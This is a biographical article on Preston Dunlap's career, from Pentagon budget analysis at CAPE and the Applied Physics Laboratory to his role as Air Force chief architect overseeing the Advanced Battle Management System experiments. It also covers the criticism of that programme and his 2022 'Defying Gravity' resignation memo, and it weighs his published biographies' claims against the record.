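# Preston Dunlap: from Pentagon budget analyst to Air Force chief architect and investor

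## Education, first jobs and defence analysis, 1990s to 2019

Preston Dunlap is an American defence analyst, technologist and investor. In 2019 he became chief architect of the US Department of the Air Force, which now contains both the Air Force and the Space Force. He was the first person to hold the post, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Preston Dunlap*. He resigned in 2022 and founded Arkenstone Ventures, an investment and advisory firm. For about sixteen years before the Air Force hired him, he worked on how the Pentagon spends its money, first on the Defense Secretary's staff and then at a university laboratory.

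### How the Pentagon plans and buys

The Department of Defense plans its spending five years ahead. Every year the Army, Navy, Air Force and defence agencies propose what to fund over that period. The Secretary of Defense's staff check the proposals against national strategy and each other, and the Secretary or the deputy settles disputes. The resulting plan is called the Future Years Defense Program. Congress generally votes money one year at a time, and the department reopens the plan the following year.

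A military service that wants a new aircraft has an incentive to underestimate its price, so the Secretary of Defense relies on the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), which has no stake in the aircraft, for a second opinion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Dr. Jamie M. Morin*, an official biography of one of CAPE's directors, describes the office's task as weighing plans, programmes and budgets against defence objectives, expected threats, allied contributions and the money available, and making sure that cost estimates are sound. The office descends from the Systems Analysis staff that Robert McNamara set up as Secretary in the 1960s. CAPE only advises the Secretary, who makes the decisions, and this distinction matters for several of the claims about Dunlap's career.

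Acquisition is the Pentagon's word for defining, developing, testing and buying equipment and software. A programme of record is a purchase with its own approved line in the five-year plan; an experiment or a prototype usually has no such line. If a company builds a working prototype on a small research contract and nobody has already put a purchase into the plan, the units that like the prototype have no money to buy it in quantity. They must wait at least another budget cycle, and small firms can run out of cash during the wait. People in the trade call this gap between prototype and large-scale purchase the valley of death.

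### Education and early jobs

Dunlap has a bachelor's degree in computer science and political science from Duke University and a master's in operations research and management science from George Mason University. Operations research uses mathematics and modelling to choose between courses of action, such as how to divide a fixed sum among ships, aircraft and satellites. This is close to the work CAPE does. Johns Hopkins APL (2016), his employer at the time, listed both degrees in a press release. Later biographies also list them, but without years.

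The sources are less consistent about Harvard. The Potomac Officers Club's *Preston Dunlap*, a speaker biography from his time as chief architect, describes him as a graduate of the university's National Security Senior Executive program. WestExec's *Preston Dunlap*, from a consulting firm he later joined as a senior adviser, describes him as a former "Harvard National Security Executive Fellow". A course for senior officials is usually different from a fellowship, and the earlier, plainer description is safer.

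Dunlap began his career in the private sector. According to GovCon Wire's *SOSi Hires Former Air Force Chief Architect Preston Dunlap*, he co-founded NeoSpire, where he was also an engineer, and worked for Tobek Technical Services as a software architect. The Potomac Officers Club names neither company, but describes him as an early member of a fast-growing technology start-up who also worked at an agile software firm, one that builds software in short cycles and shows users working versions along the way. In Technology Magazine's *Preston Dunlap*, he recalled the start-up as "five people in a townhouse" in the years before cloud computing. This was probably NeoSpire, though the magazine does not name it. None of these accounts gives dates.

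About a year after he left the Air Force, Dunlap explained his move into government to the podcast host Miller in *Mastering Billion-Dollar Tech Investments & Galactic Defense featuring Preston Dunlap*. His grandfather, a farm boy with no formal engineering training, served as an engineer in the Army Air Corps in the Second World War. He fitted wings from downed aircraft onto other fuselages so that pilots could fly again. Dunlap said he wanted to bring similar improvisation to the people who serve and get technology to them quickly.

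### On the Defense Secretary's staff

APL wrote that Dunlap had spent more than 11 years in the Office of the Secretary of Defense before he joined the laboratory in 2014, so he arrived at the Pentagon in about 2003. By the time he left, he belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service. His posts included deputy manager for information management and analysis, deputy director of the Simulation and Analysis Center, chief of staff to the director of CAPE, and director of program analysis.

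With the simulations, budget analysts could change the mix of forces in a model of a possible war, compare the results and use them to support their arguments. As director of program analysis, Dunlap worked on the trade-offs, which he described to Miller as choosing between more space, more navy or more submarines, and deciding how many missiles to buy. He also took his teams to see the sites, equipment and people represented in their figures. What they saw did not always match the studies, and he thought some decisions would have been wrong without the visits.

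Two cases show what this kind of analysis involves, and how hard it is to pick out one analyst's share in the outcome.

The first is the B-21, the Air Force's new stealth bomber. The Potomac Officers Club credits Dunlap with having "started" the programme and led a study called the Long Range Strike Front End Assessment. A front-end assessment comes early in the budget cycle so that the Secretary can settle a large question before the services plan around their own answers. For long-range strike, the analyst begins with the targets a president might want to hit and the air defences around them. The options include a stealthy bomber that flies into defended airspace, an older aircraft that launches missiles from outside it, and a submarine that fires from the sea. The analyst then estimates what each would cost over decades and what would have to come out of the five-year plan to make room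 for it.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates stopped an Air Force bomber project in 2009, then announced a new one in January 2011 that would use proven technology to limit cost and delay. Dunlap's posts at CAPE make it plausible that he led the study between those two decisions, but his biographies are the only source for the claim. Northrop Grumman won the contract in October 2015, and the aircraft was named the B-21 the following year. APL's press release, issued less than three months after the contract award, mentions neither the study nor the bomber. Even if Dunlap did lead the study, "started" is too strong, because an analyst can argue for a bomber, but Gates chose to proceed, Congress funded the programme and the Air Force ran it.

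The second case is better documented. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped federal spending and enforced the caps with automatic cuts, which meant a loss of roughly $50 billion a year for the Pentagon. In March 2013, as the cuts began to take effect, the new defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, ordered a Strategic Choices and Management Review to work out what the department would give up if they continued. His deputy, Ashton Carter, led the review, working with General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That July Hagel said the choice was broadly between a smaller force with modern weapons and a larger one that would put off modernisation for years.

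Five years later, Dunlap told Congress that he had led the part of the review that dealt with the defence agencies. He was director of program analysis and chief of staff at CAPE at the time. His testimony, given in April 2018, is printed in the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Oversight and Reform of the Department of Defense ‘4th Estate’* (2019). The defence agencies belong to what Pentagon officials call the Fourth Estate, the parts of the department outside the military services. Some run payroll, grocery stores and schools, while others run missile defence and intelligence.

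He brought in the head of every agency, went through the organisation chart with each, and asked what they were doing and why. From these meetings he identified six false assumptions that he thought had spoiled this review and earlier ones. One was that an agency's appropriated budget is its total budget. By his 2018 figures, which left out classified spending, Congress appropriated about $65 billion a year for the agencies, but they spent more than $116 billion. They could spend more because the services and other customers also pay them for work through what the Pentagon calls working capital funds.

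Another false belief, Dunlap said, was that agencies can absorb cuts and do the same work. To save money, the department may have to accept "doing less for less", and bureaucracies find it harder to drop a mission than to trim its funding. He opposed what he called "peanut butter" cuts, which take the same 10 percent from everyone, and preferred to take money from obsolete work and protect the rest. He also rejected the belief that reorganisation is the answer. His team had compared putting all the agencies under one leader with grouping them by mission. He said only "maybe" to having the same person oversee an intelligence agency, a grocery store and missile defence, and thought it useful to ask how much that leader would know about each mission. He did not think more metrics and reports could replace a leader who understood the agency's work.

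All this is Dunlap's own account, but he gave it for the record, on a specific point, to a committee whose chairman had just introduced him as a former CAPE official. It is good evidence that he led one strand of the review. His biographies make larger claims, which grew over time. The Potomac Officers Club described "a lead role" in which he identified options and risks for meeting the cuts. In 2022, the SmallSat Show's *Preston C. Dunlap, Chief Architect Officer* stated that the Secretary had "hand-selected" him and that he had "identified $50 billion of savings per year".

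That last figure, $50 billion, cannot describe the part of the review he told Congress about, because it is more than three-quarters of the $65 billion that Congress gave the agencies. The sentence either credits him with the work of the whole review or presents the size of the cut that the law required as savings he found. The Potomac wording is much closer to what he said in 2018.

### The Applied Physics Laboratory

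In 2014 Dunlap moved to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland that works largely for the US government. He joined as a national security fellow to build partnerships across the laboratory and with government. On 11 January 2016 APL made him executive for National Security Analysis, one of its 11 mission areas, which produces studies and technology for senior decision makers.

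Some of that work concerned commercial space. Dunlap told Miller that in about 2015 he was one of a small group in the defence community arguing that cheaper launches would soon let private satellite operators outnumber governments, and that the United States needed policies for a domain where government was no longer the main developer or operator. He said this led to a series of exercises for the offices of "the last two" vice presidents, in which cabinet secretaries and the leaders of the National Security Council and the National Space Council considered what the change would require of each agency. He named only Mike Pence, but the timing suggests the other was Joe Biden. The Potomac Officers Club also mentions programmes in support of the vice president and cabinet secretaries, but both accounts come from Dunlap's side, and neither covers what the officials decided.

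It is unclear when Dunlap first made the case for hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. In a 2023 interview, he said he had tried "almost a decade ago" to persuade the department to invest in them seriously. By his account, one Secretary of Defense turned him down and the next created a programme based on his case. He named neither man, but the timing suggests that Hagel refused and Carter approved. Carter became Secretary in 2015, when Dunlap was already at APL. Yet the Potomac Officers Club lists hypersonics among the efforts Dunlap started for Gates and Leon Panetta, who had both left office by early 2013. The two versions would be consistent if Dunlap misremembered the date.

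The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had flown an experimental hypersonic glider in 2010 and 2011, so Dunlap can hardly have introduced the Pentagon to the idea. His claim makes more sense if he meant that he helped move the technology from research into a funded programme.

Dunlap was interested in artificial intelligence and hypersonics by 18 April 2018, when he testified at a hearing in a personal capacity. He named both as scattered missions that might need more attention from senior leaders, either in existing agencies or in new ones of their own.

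The hearing was mainly about a plan by the committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, to cut the Fourth Estate by 25 percent and close seven agencies. Dunlap calculated that closing six of them would save about 2 percent, and said the seventh closure was closer to a transfer of work. To approach 25 percent, he said, Congress would have to consider closing bases and cutting military schools and grocery stores, all of which its members had tended to protect. He also warned that cutting an agency can be like squeezing a balloon, with the same work turning up elsewhere, unless someone follows the cut through to the end. The other witness, the former Pentagon management official Peter Levine, agreed that savings were possible but thought 25 percent unrealistic with so much of the budget off limits.

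The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s ‘flexible’ negotiating style could make or break North Korea talks* reported Dunlap's calculations, but they did not change the chairman's mind. Thornberry included the full plan in the committee's draft defence bill, according to the same newspaper's *Mac Thornberry unveils $717 billion budget plan for the Pentagon*. Dunlap stayed at APL until 2019, when the Air Force appointed him chief architect, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Preston Dunlap to Head ABMS as Air Force Chief Architect*.

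### How far to trust the biographies

Employers and event organisers wrote most of the published accounts of these years, presumably from material that Dunlap supplied. The accounts are consistent in outline, and the congressional record confirms his senior CAPE posts, his job at APL and his testimony. The problems in the accounts are mostly with claims about scale.

In one minor discrepancy, the Potomac Officers Club and the SmallSat Show say Dunlap served four Secretaries of Defense before 2014, while he told Miller he had served five. Four is consistent with the dates, since Donald Rumsfeld, Gates, Panetta and Hagel held the office between 2003 and 2014. The fifth may be someone he worked for later.

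Dunlap's job titles also changed in later accounts. APL's press release lists him as deputy director of the Simulation and Analysis Center, while WestExec lists him as "Director of Joint Warfighting Simulation and Analysis". The Potomac Officers Club describes him as a senior analyst for space and intelligence programmes, which closely resembles WestExec's "Director for Space and Intelligence". These could be separate jobs, since APL did not claim to list every post, but the later titles are all more senior than the earlier ones. WestExec also includes a Counter-Terrorism Analysis Center that the others omit.

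According to the SmallSat Show, Dunlap shaped a $650 billion defence budget, while according to WestExec he ran a $750 billion investment process for several Secretaries. In 2018, four years after leaving the Pentagon, he described $65 billion as roughly a tenth of the budget, which implies a total of about $650 billion. The $750 billion figure seems to come from a budget later than those he worked on at the Pentagon.

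WestExec also credits him with having "incubated over $250 Billion" of new defence and intelligence programmes. Its examples include the B-21, hypersonic missiles, work from his Air Force years and several classified projects. The firm does not break down the total or say whether it covers development, purchase or decades of operation, which are very different amounts for a bomber. "Incubated" is not a budget term and could mean anything from writing the first study to running the programme. Without those details, outsiders cannot check the figure, and it does not measure Dunlap's own contribution.

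## Chief architect of the Air Force and Space Force, 2019 to 2022

The Air Force created the post of chief architect in October 2018, five months before it hired Dunlap. The idea came from the office of Will Roper, the service's civilian acquisition chief. Roper wanted aircraft, satellites, radars and computers to share data and work as one system. Each belonged to a different programme with its own budget and contractor, and nobody was responsible for making them fit together. Inside Defense quotes Roper as saying the job needed someone who "acts like an architect that's an analyst". Dunlap fit that description because he had spent years on trade-off studies.

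### The post and its limits

The Air Force announced Dunlap's appointment on 8 March 2019, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Hires JHU Applied Physics Lab NatSec Exec*. It told him to develop combat capability through "families of systems", sets of separately bought equipment that must work together. He would weigh cost against performance across each set, leave room in designs for later additions, and define the interfaces and standards that let machines use each other's data. His first task was the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), but the defence reporter Valerie Insinna noted that the wording allowed his responsibilities to grow beyond it.

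The Air Force did not give Dunlap control of the programmes he was supposed to connect. According to *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the October 2018 memorandum that created his post let programme managers and the programme executive officers above them keep all their existing authority. The chief architect worked alongside them and took any dispute he could not settle to Roper's office.

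In November 2019 that office let him choose and fund ABMS projects for the executive officers to carry out. GAO found no document that allowed him to redirect work the officers had started with their own budgets. For example, he could pay for a new radio but had no clear power to make a fighter's programme office install it.

Dunlap later wrote in his resignation letter that he had arrived to find "no budget, no authority, no alignment of vision, no people", Breaking Defense reported. The audit's findings support his claim about authority. His claim about the budget is more accurate for his arrival than for his tenure as a whole, since ABMS had received $172 million by the time of the audit. His influence over the other offices depended heavily on Roper's support, and Roper left in January 2021.

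### What ABMS was for

In 2017 the Air Force planned ABMS to replace the E-3 AWACS, a Boeing 707-based radar aircraft whose crew track other aircraft. Aviation Week's *Kendall Previews New Modernization Agenda For U.S. Air Force* explains that the E-3 is increasingly vulnerable to long-range missiles because it is big and slow and constantly emits radar signals. Roper and his colleagues proposed spreading the work across many smaller sensors and automated command posts.

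The plan soon grew. In December 2018 the service cancelled a successor to the E-8C JSTARS, an aircraft that tracked ground vehicles, and expected ABMS to do that job eventually. In April 2019 Air Force leaders told Congress that ABMS would connect every sensor to every "shooter", the military's term for whatever fires a weapon. By November ABMS was the Air Force's contribution to Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to share battlefield data across all the services.

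Officials at Northern Command, which defends the United States homeland, described the existing method for assessing a threat in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moving from Situational Awareness to C2* (2020). Someone watching a radar sees possible Russian bombers heading for Alaska and picks up the phone. Someone else types the details into a chat service, while another office lists the available refuelling tankers on a PowerPoint slide. A colonel hears all this by phone and decides whether the country is at risk. By then, about 12 minutes may have passed without the people involved sharing a single view of the situation.

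ABMS would replace the calls with a chain of software and radios:

1. A sensor detects something. If its data link is incompatible with the others, a translator called gatewayONE converts the message.
2. The data goes to cloudONE, a shared computing network. A companion product, edgeONE, stores data at the user's end if the connection fails and updates it when the connection returns.
3. FuseONE merges the feeds, and omniaONE displays the result on a single map. SmartONE uses artificial intelligence to point out changes, such as bombers missing from an airfield.
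4. The commander picks a response, and commandONE sends the order to the crew or weapon.

Roper chose the "ONE" names so that budget officials would see that the parts belonged together. There were 28 of these development areas by January 2020, many of them barely defined. GAO noted that the description of cloudONE did not specify how much data it should store, how many people would use it or how fast it should run.

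### How the on-ramps worked

In an ordinary programme, the service writes detailed requirements, a contractor spends years building to them, and operators test the product near the end. Dunlap and Roper involved operators near the beginning. Roper told the Defense Writers Group in November 2019 that there would be "connectathons" every four months and said, "We will not slip them." The Air Force later called these events on-ramps.

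A combatant command, one of the headquarters that would run a war, designed the scenario. Companies brought products that were close to ready, and military operators used them and said what was wrong. At the second on-ramp, some programmers sat with the operators and fixed faulty code in about a minute. The Air Force then used evaluation reports to help decide what to drop and what to try again.

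Roper wanted successful companies to compete for ABMS money outside the normal budget cycle so that they could avoid the funding gap known as the valley of death. The Air Force placed approved firms on an umbrella contract through which it could order work as needs arose. In the U.S. Air Force's *More companies enter ABMS innovation pipeline*, Dunlap said this would bring in start-ups and commercial technology firms alongside the usual contractors. One group of added companies included AT&T and the much smaller Cogniac and NanoVMs.

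The four-month schedule lasted for one event. The Air Force canceled the on-ramp planned for April 2020 because of the pandemic and held the next one at the end of August, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### Eglin, December 2019

The first on-ramp ran from 16 to 18 December 2019 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Northern Command wrote a scenario in which cruise missiles threatened the United States. Unmanned QF-16 jets stood in for the missiles. The participants included Air Force F-22 and F-35 fighters, Navy F-35s, the destroyer USS *Thomas Hudner*, an Army rocket artillery unit and special forces on the ground. When sensors detected the threat, new software and a mesh network, in which each node can relay messages for others, sent the same information to all these forces, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Navy, Army conduct first real-world test of Advanced Battle Management*.

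Roper said that 26 of the 28 items worked, which he thought was too high a success rate for an experiment. However, C4ISRNET's *The US Air Force tested its Advanced Battle Management System* (2020) described the standard for success as only "some semblance of functionality", and Dunlap said he was happy "even with 10 percent solutions" after three and a half months of preparation.

An AC-130 gunship passed data through SpaceX's Starlink satellites, although Dunlap gave few details. Operators also used a cloud-based command application, which handled data classified up to secret, instead of the fixed computers of an air operations centre. The best-known failure involved robot dogs that Special Operations Command brought for patrols. Nobody could connect their video feeds to the network.

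There is little evidence that any decision at Eglin depended on AI. The Air Force said ABMS would use machine learning to process sensor data faster, but did not credit it with a particular step in the exercise. The main achievement was getting the same information to many units at once. One Northern Command officer later recalled that people who had watched the exercise said they had seen shared awareness, but asked where the command and control was.

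The Air Force had awarded about $8 million in contracts for gatewayONE, which was supposed to connect several kinds of aircraft through government-owned equipment. GAO wrote that the demonstration at Eglin showed some data transfer but did not directly address that purpose.

### The cruise missile shoot-down, September 2020

The second on-ramp, from 31 August to 3 September 2020, was much larger. It involved 70 industry teams, 65 government teams, 35 kinds of military platform and four national test ranges, according to Charles Pope's official Air Force account, *Advanced Battle Management System field test brings Joint Force together*. Northern Command and Space Command led it from a temporary control centre at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland.

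The planners scripted a crisis with Russia that began overseas, moved to cyber attacks and the jamming of satellites, and ended with six cruise missiles aimed at the United States. BQM-167 target drones stood in for the missiles over White Sands in New Mexico. The sensors tracking them included an Army Sentinel radar and new towers from the start-up Anduril that combined radar with infrared cameras. Five companies supplied competing versions of the shared map, according to Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2* (2020).

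This time, AI software combined the sensor tracks with data on which forces were ready, helped identify the cruise missiles and offered the commander a menu of responses, from which the commander chose. Dunlap said that in about half the cases the order to strike then went "machine to machine", meaning the crew received the target's position digitally and accepted the task on screen, with no phone call or chat message. He said this meant "no human error". Sending the position digitally does remove the risk of someone mistyping a coordinate, but the software can still misidentify an aircraft and the commander can still choose badly.

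The event became known for the moment an Army howitzer destroyed a target drone with a hypervelocity projectile, a guided shell much faster than an ordinary one. The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reaper, Howitzer, Rocket Toting F-16 All Shoot Down Mock Cruise Missiles* (2020) reported that an MQ-9 drone and an F-16 also shot down targets, but that all these defences were still experimental. Roper declined to say whether the participants had defeated all six targets, according to Defense News' *Behind the scenes of the US Air Force's second test* (2020).

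In Breaking Defense's *Picking 1st ABMS Capabilities A Top Issue At Air Force Corona* (2020), Roper compared the howitzer shot to Sputnik and to AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, because AI had done something "that could not have been done otherwise". But the chief engineer of the Navy team that developed the gun system said in Naval Surface Warfare Center Dahlgren Division's *Showing the Skills* (2021) that the system had operated "independently of all other ABMS sensors". It shared its tracks with the network, and a commander could use the network to order it to fire.

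The exercise connected the gun to a wider command system, and the order may well have arrived faster than a phone call. But a proper test of "any sensor, any shooter" would require the gun to hit a target that only another unit's radar could detect.

Links between the test ranges also dropped out during the day, partly because of the weather. In rehearsals, some feeds had reached the control centre five minutes late, a long delay when a cruise missile is approaching. General Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, nevertheless said he was no longer a sceptic about AI. Roper thought the tools that suggested courses of action needed more work, although VanHerck and operators from other commands would have taken them as they were.

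### Getting the F-22 and F-35 to talk

The F-22 and F-35 are the Air Force's most advanced fighters, and each has a stealthy data link that the other cannot read. At Eglin, contractors put radios for both links on a ground rig, and the jets exchanged data through it as they flew overhead. Dunlap said the team had to translate the messages, move them between frequencies and keep them secure, all at the same time.

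Next, on 9 December 2020, a Valkyrie drone carried the translator, gatewayONE, on a flight with an F-35 and an F-22 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The drone lost its communications shortly after a rocket-assisted take-off. Roper suspected a loose connector, according to C4ISRNET's *Here's why the Valkyrie drone couldn't translate between an F-35 and F-22* (2020).

The team used a second translator on the ground and met nine of its 18 objectives. An F-35 passed a target cue to an F-22, and both jets received data that normally stays in an operations centre. C4ISRNET could not establish how this test differed from the Eglin test, apart from the drone. The official release, U.S. Air Force's *gatewayONE and attritableONE test moves joint force one step closer to "IoT.mil"* (2020), suggests some progress. It describes the cue between the fighters as a first and says the information appeared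 on the aircraft's own displays.

Dunlap argued that the Air Force's usual response to a new data link, fitting new radios and antennas to its aircraft, was slow and expensive and took up scarce space. A small translator could ride on whatever was already flying nearby, and having several routes for a message would make it more likely to arrive. He did not present the translator as the final answer, since software might yet solve the problem. "Not everything worked, that's okay," he told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is reasonable for a prototype if there is a plan to fix it and buy it.

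### Pandemic devices and laptops

Some of the ABMS work reached users much sooner because the pandemic created an immediate need. Dunlap's team had planned an April 2020 demonstration of devices that let people read classified information outside the office without storing it on them. When the demonstration was called off, the Air Force began sending thousands of the devices to military personnel and health care providers, according to Defense News' *Air Force rolls out Advanced Battle Management System devices in COVID-19 fight* (2020).

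The service also hired Google and Palantir to support Northern Command's COVID-19 relief work. Roper told reporters in May 2020 that their tools would give commanders an overall picture of the effort, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Uses COVID-19 As ABMS Testbed*. The planned dataONE product would hold classified and unclassified data from different sources.

A later project addressed the problem that small teams sent to remote places could not count on their work laptops being useful there. On 1 February, apparently in 2022, Dunlap announced that the teams could start taking their laptops on deployments that summer and expect them to work, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. If the year is right, he resigned before the change was due.

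### The objections

GAO published its audit on 16 April 2020, when the Air Force was asking for another $302 million for ABMS in fiscal 2021. The service had started development without firm requirements, a plan for maturing the technology, a cost estimate or an analysis of whether it could afford the result. Officials had told the auditors in December 2019 that no overall plan existed.

The auditors pointed to earlier military networks that had failed, including the Army's Future Combat System, cancelled in 2011 partly because its technology was not ready. Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, Dunlap's old office, warned that ABMS was bigger than any of those programmes. It called the effort high-risk and said the Air Force had not given enough detail to show it could avoid the same problems.

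Dunlap told GAO that projects lasting four to six months would make companies compete more often and get proven equipment to users sooner. Other officials said they would use only mature technology. GAO answered that the service could not know whether the technology was mature until it had decided what it needed. GAO had the stronger argument, because even though short projects limit the loss on any one bad radio, Congress would still not know what the network would cost or which aircraft would need changes to use it.

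The Air Force accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, but its chief of staff, General David Goldfein, criticised the audit. He suggested that it was out of date and that the auditors lacked access to classified information. GAO rejected both suggestions.

Congress's defence committees repeatedly objected that the Air Force had no defined way to turn the best products from the demonstrations into programmes of record. House appropriators sought to restrict both the $302 million request and the exercises. After Congress cut the fiscal 2021 budget, the Air Force scaled back an on-ramp in Europe and cancelled one planned for the Pacific.

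Dunlap argued that plans should stay loose because the side able to adapt fastest would win. "We have to bake agility into the recipe," he said after the second on-ramp. Roper added that the Pentagon's rules for judging a purchase by cost, schedule and performance made little sense for a network that would change every four months. But adaptability did not solve the problem Congress had identified. In September 2020 Roper said ten capabilities were ready for Northern Command, Space Command and the North American air defence command. To adopt one fully, a command would have to give up a system it already relied on, so he asked the commands to run the new tools beside the old ones in part of their operations rooms.

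In November 2020 the Air Force made its Rapid Capabilities Office responsible for designing and buying ABMS. This partly addressed GAO's complaint about unclear authority, but it also reduced Dunlap's role, though he kept the on-ramps. Shortly before leaving in January 2021, Roper delivered a plan for the first product, a communications system carried by KC-46 refuelling tankers.

Frank Kendall became Air Force Secretary in July 2021 and ended plans for further on-ramps. That September he said the programme had not focused enough on "specific, measurable improvements and operational outcomes". He wanted experiments only if they led to such improvements or reduced the risk of a later purchase. Andrew Hunter, who became the acquisition chief, made a similar point in Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Leaders Adopting New Acquisition Philosophy*, saying the service could run an infinite number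 of "cool and interesting" demonstrations but had to deliver something usable soon.

In his resignation letter, Dunlap defended the experiments as a way to "shock the system", citing Starlink and the pandemic telework tools. These examples show that his team could move quickly, but only the telework tools meet Kendall's test, and the Air Force had not started ABMS to provide them. When Dunlap resigned, Kendall praised his performance but said the department still had nobody in charge of the overall design of systems that had to work together, a gap Roper had created the post to fill.

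### What reached the field

By January 2023 the Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to ABMS without delivering any new capabilities, according to GAO's *Battle Management* (2023). The auditors evidently did not count the telework devices, which people had been using since 2020. They attributed the lack of results partly to repeated changes in plans and management, so the on-ramps were not the only cause.

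The tanker project grew most clearly out of the Eglin experiment. It would let F-35s exchange data with command centres on the ground through a KC-46. The Rapid Capabilities Office had included the F-22, then dropped it, partly because the Air Force expected to rely less on that fighter. Problems with the F-35 data links had delayed the first two prototypes by almost a year, to fiscal 2024.

The Air Force also continued to pursue the idea of commanding forces through a shared cloud. It gave Science Applications International Corporation a $112 million contract to integrate the software for a new air defence system, according to the U.S. Air Force's *ABMS moves forward on cloud-based C2*. Northern Command and the North American air defence command expected a first version in late 2023. The system, however, started from Pathfinder, a prototype that already combined and analysed the two commands'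 radar data.

By September 2021, Air Force leaders had abandoned the original purpose of ABMS, which was to replace the E-3 with a distributed network. They were pushing instead to buy the E-7, another large radar aircraft, based on the Boeing 737.

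## The 2022 resignation and the "Defying Gravity" memo

Dunlap had signed on as chief architect for two years and later agreed to stay for a third. On 18 April 2022 he handed in his resignation and posted a long memo on LinkedIn about how the Pentagon could adopt technology faster. Bloomberg, which had interviewed him, broke the news, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Outgoing 1st Chief Architect Officer Offers 4 Steps*.

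Dunlap called the memo a "playbook" for the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Another Pentagon Official Exits* (2022) said it was nine pages long, while other outlets counted eight. He compared changing a large organisation to defying gravity, which he described as hard but not impossible. He listed tradition, risk aversion, budgeting and the "frozen middle" among the forces that drag new ideas back to the status quo, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon official resigns, issues warning about US losing technological battle* (2022). He added that while he was writing, he was told that the phone lines at the Pentagon's IT help desk were down.

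### The four steps

Dunlap called his first step "shock the system". He complained that government products are too often obsolete by the time they are finished, and that no business could survive this way. He proposed working like SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. Roza (2022) noted in *Air Force technology czar compares dealing with Pentagon bureaucracy to fighting gravity* that Dunlap gave few specifics on how an official could do this inside a stagnant bureaucracy.

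As proof, Dunlap listed "firsts" from his first two years. They included the cruise missile shoot-down, the exchange of data between the F-22 and F-35, and an algorithm that assigned tasks to sensors in space, in the air and on the ground. He also claimed the first use of AI in kill chains, the military's term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The list also included "zero trust" networks, which check every user and device repeatedly, and DevSecOps, which means building security into software as programmers write it.

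Some of these claims need qualifying. The gun that hit the drone operated independently of the network's other sensors, and the December 2020 test with the two fighters met only half its objectives. When describing the fighters, Roza linked to an account of a different flight, in which a U-2 spy plane carried the translator. ClearanceJobs' *Another Top DoD Official Says Goodbye to the Pentagon* (2022) credits the Pentagon's DevSecOps initiative to Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer.

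The list shows that a small office could set up ambitious trials quickly. It is weaker support for the comparison with SpaceX, which decides for itself whether to fly the rockets it tests and then sells the launches. Dunlap could run a test, but other officials decided whether to buy what worked.

The second step, "flip the acquisition script", was a set of changes to how the Pentagon buys. Dunlap wanted it to use existing commercial technology before inventing its own, and to replace hundreds of separate contracts with a less wasteful system. He also wanted it to draw on private and venture capital, and to make combatant commanders try new technology in large experiments. In the Bloomberg interview he said that the defence industry had shrunk from dozens of companies during the Cold War to a handful, and that this was bad for competition. He thought the Pentagon should hire several companies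 at once under much more flexible contracts.

Dunlap also urged the Pentagon to invest in "outcomes, not widgets". Instead of specifying a radio's weight and frequencies, for example, an office would require that a pilot receive a target's position within a few seconds, and let companies propose how. This allows for products the office has never heard of, but someone still has to choose the outcome and measure it. Congress's auditors and Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had both faulted ABMS, Dunlap's main programme, on this point. His advice was sound, though the programme had not followed it well.

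Neither Roza nor Air & Space Forces Magazine reports an example from the memo for this step. The best evidence comes from Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, who told Bloomberg that Dunlap had brought more than 100 new commercial contractors to the Air Force. That suggests companies will come if the service makes joining easier, but it doesn't show how many of those contractors went on to sell anything in quantity.

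In his third step, "just deliver already", Dunlap attacked the habit of planning purchases over ten years or more. His example came from the pandemic, when military staff were still passing information by phone call and PowerPoint. He wrote that in fewer than 60 days his team pushed Northern Command to use software, delivered over the air, that combined infection data from companies and government agencies and tracked where new hotspots might appear. He called the result "perhaps the most comprehensive data environment in the country at the time".

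Although Dunlap is the only source for the superlative, this is still his best example, because people needed the software and used it within weeks. But conditions were unusually favourable, since the need was urgent, companies already sold suitable tools, and nobody had to modify an aircraft. The ABMS tanker project, which did involve aircraft, ran late. The pandemic work shows that the Pentagon can deliver software quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly the Pentagon can deliver a bomber, which takes years to design, test and build.

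The last step, "slay the valley of death and scale", concerned the funding gap between prototype and large-scale purchase. Dunlap warned of "devastating" strategic consequences if the Pentagon lost the heart of America's innovation base. He connected this to the problem the Air Force had hired him to solve. Before he arrived, he wrote, the service had no technical plan for how its platforms should work together, which he found "scary".

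His remedy was open architecture. The government makes sure the technical details of each connection in an aircraft or network are available, so that an outside company can build a new radar or computer to fit without depending on the original manufacturer. If several programmes use the same connections, the company can sell to all of them. Dunlap cited as examples the B-21 bomber and Next-Generation Air Dominance, the programme for the Air Force's next fighter.

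Neither program was strong evidence for open designs in April 2022. The B-21 had not yet flown, and the Air Force had not chosen a company to build the fighter. They could show that the service was asking for open designs, but not that such designs had helped any small firm cross the valley of death. A common connection also solves only part of the problem. It gives a working prototype more potential buyers, but each still needs money in its budget.

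### AI and China

Dunlap told Bloomberg that the Pentagon was behind American companies in AI, data, distributed computing, software and cybersecurity, and that the country risked losing its technological edge over potential adversaries. The next day, he said on *Fox & Friends First* that anyone with enough resources and expertise could obtain these technologies (Hill, 2022, *Pentagon official resigns, sounds alarm about US losing technological edge*). Adversaries could develop them in their own economies, and could also access much of what American companies make because the United States is an open society.

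By this argument, American companies' lead in AI gives the American military an advantage over China only if it adopts the technology sooner than the Chinese military does. Dunlap wanted the Pentagon to make better use of the companies "right here at home" and did not propose closing off access. He pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a warning against complacency.

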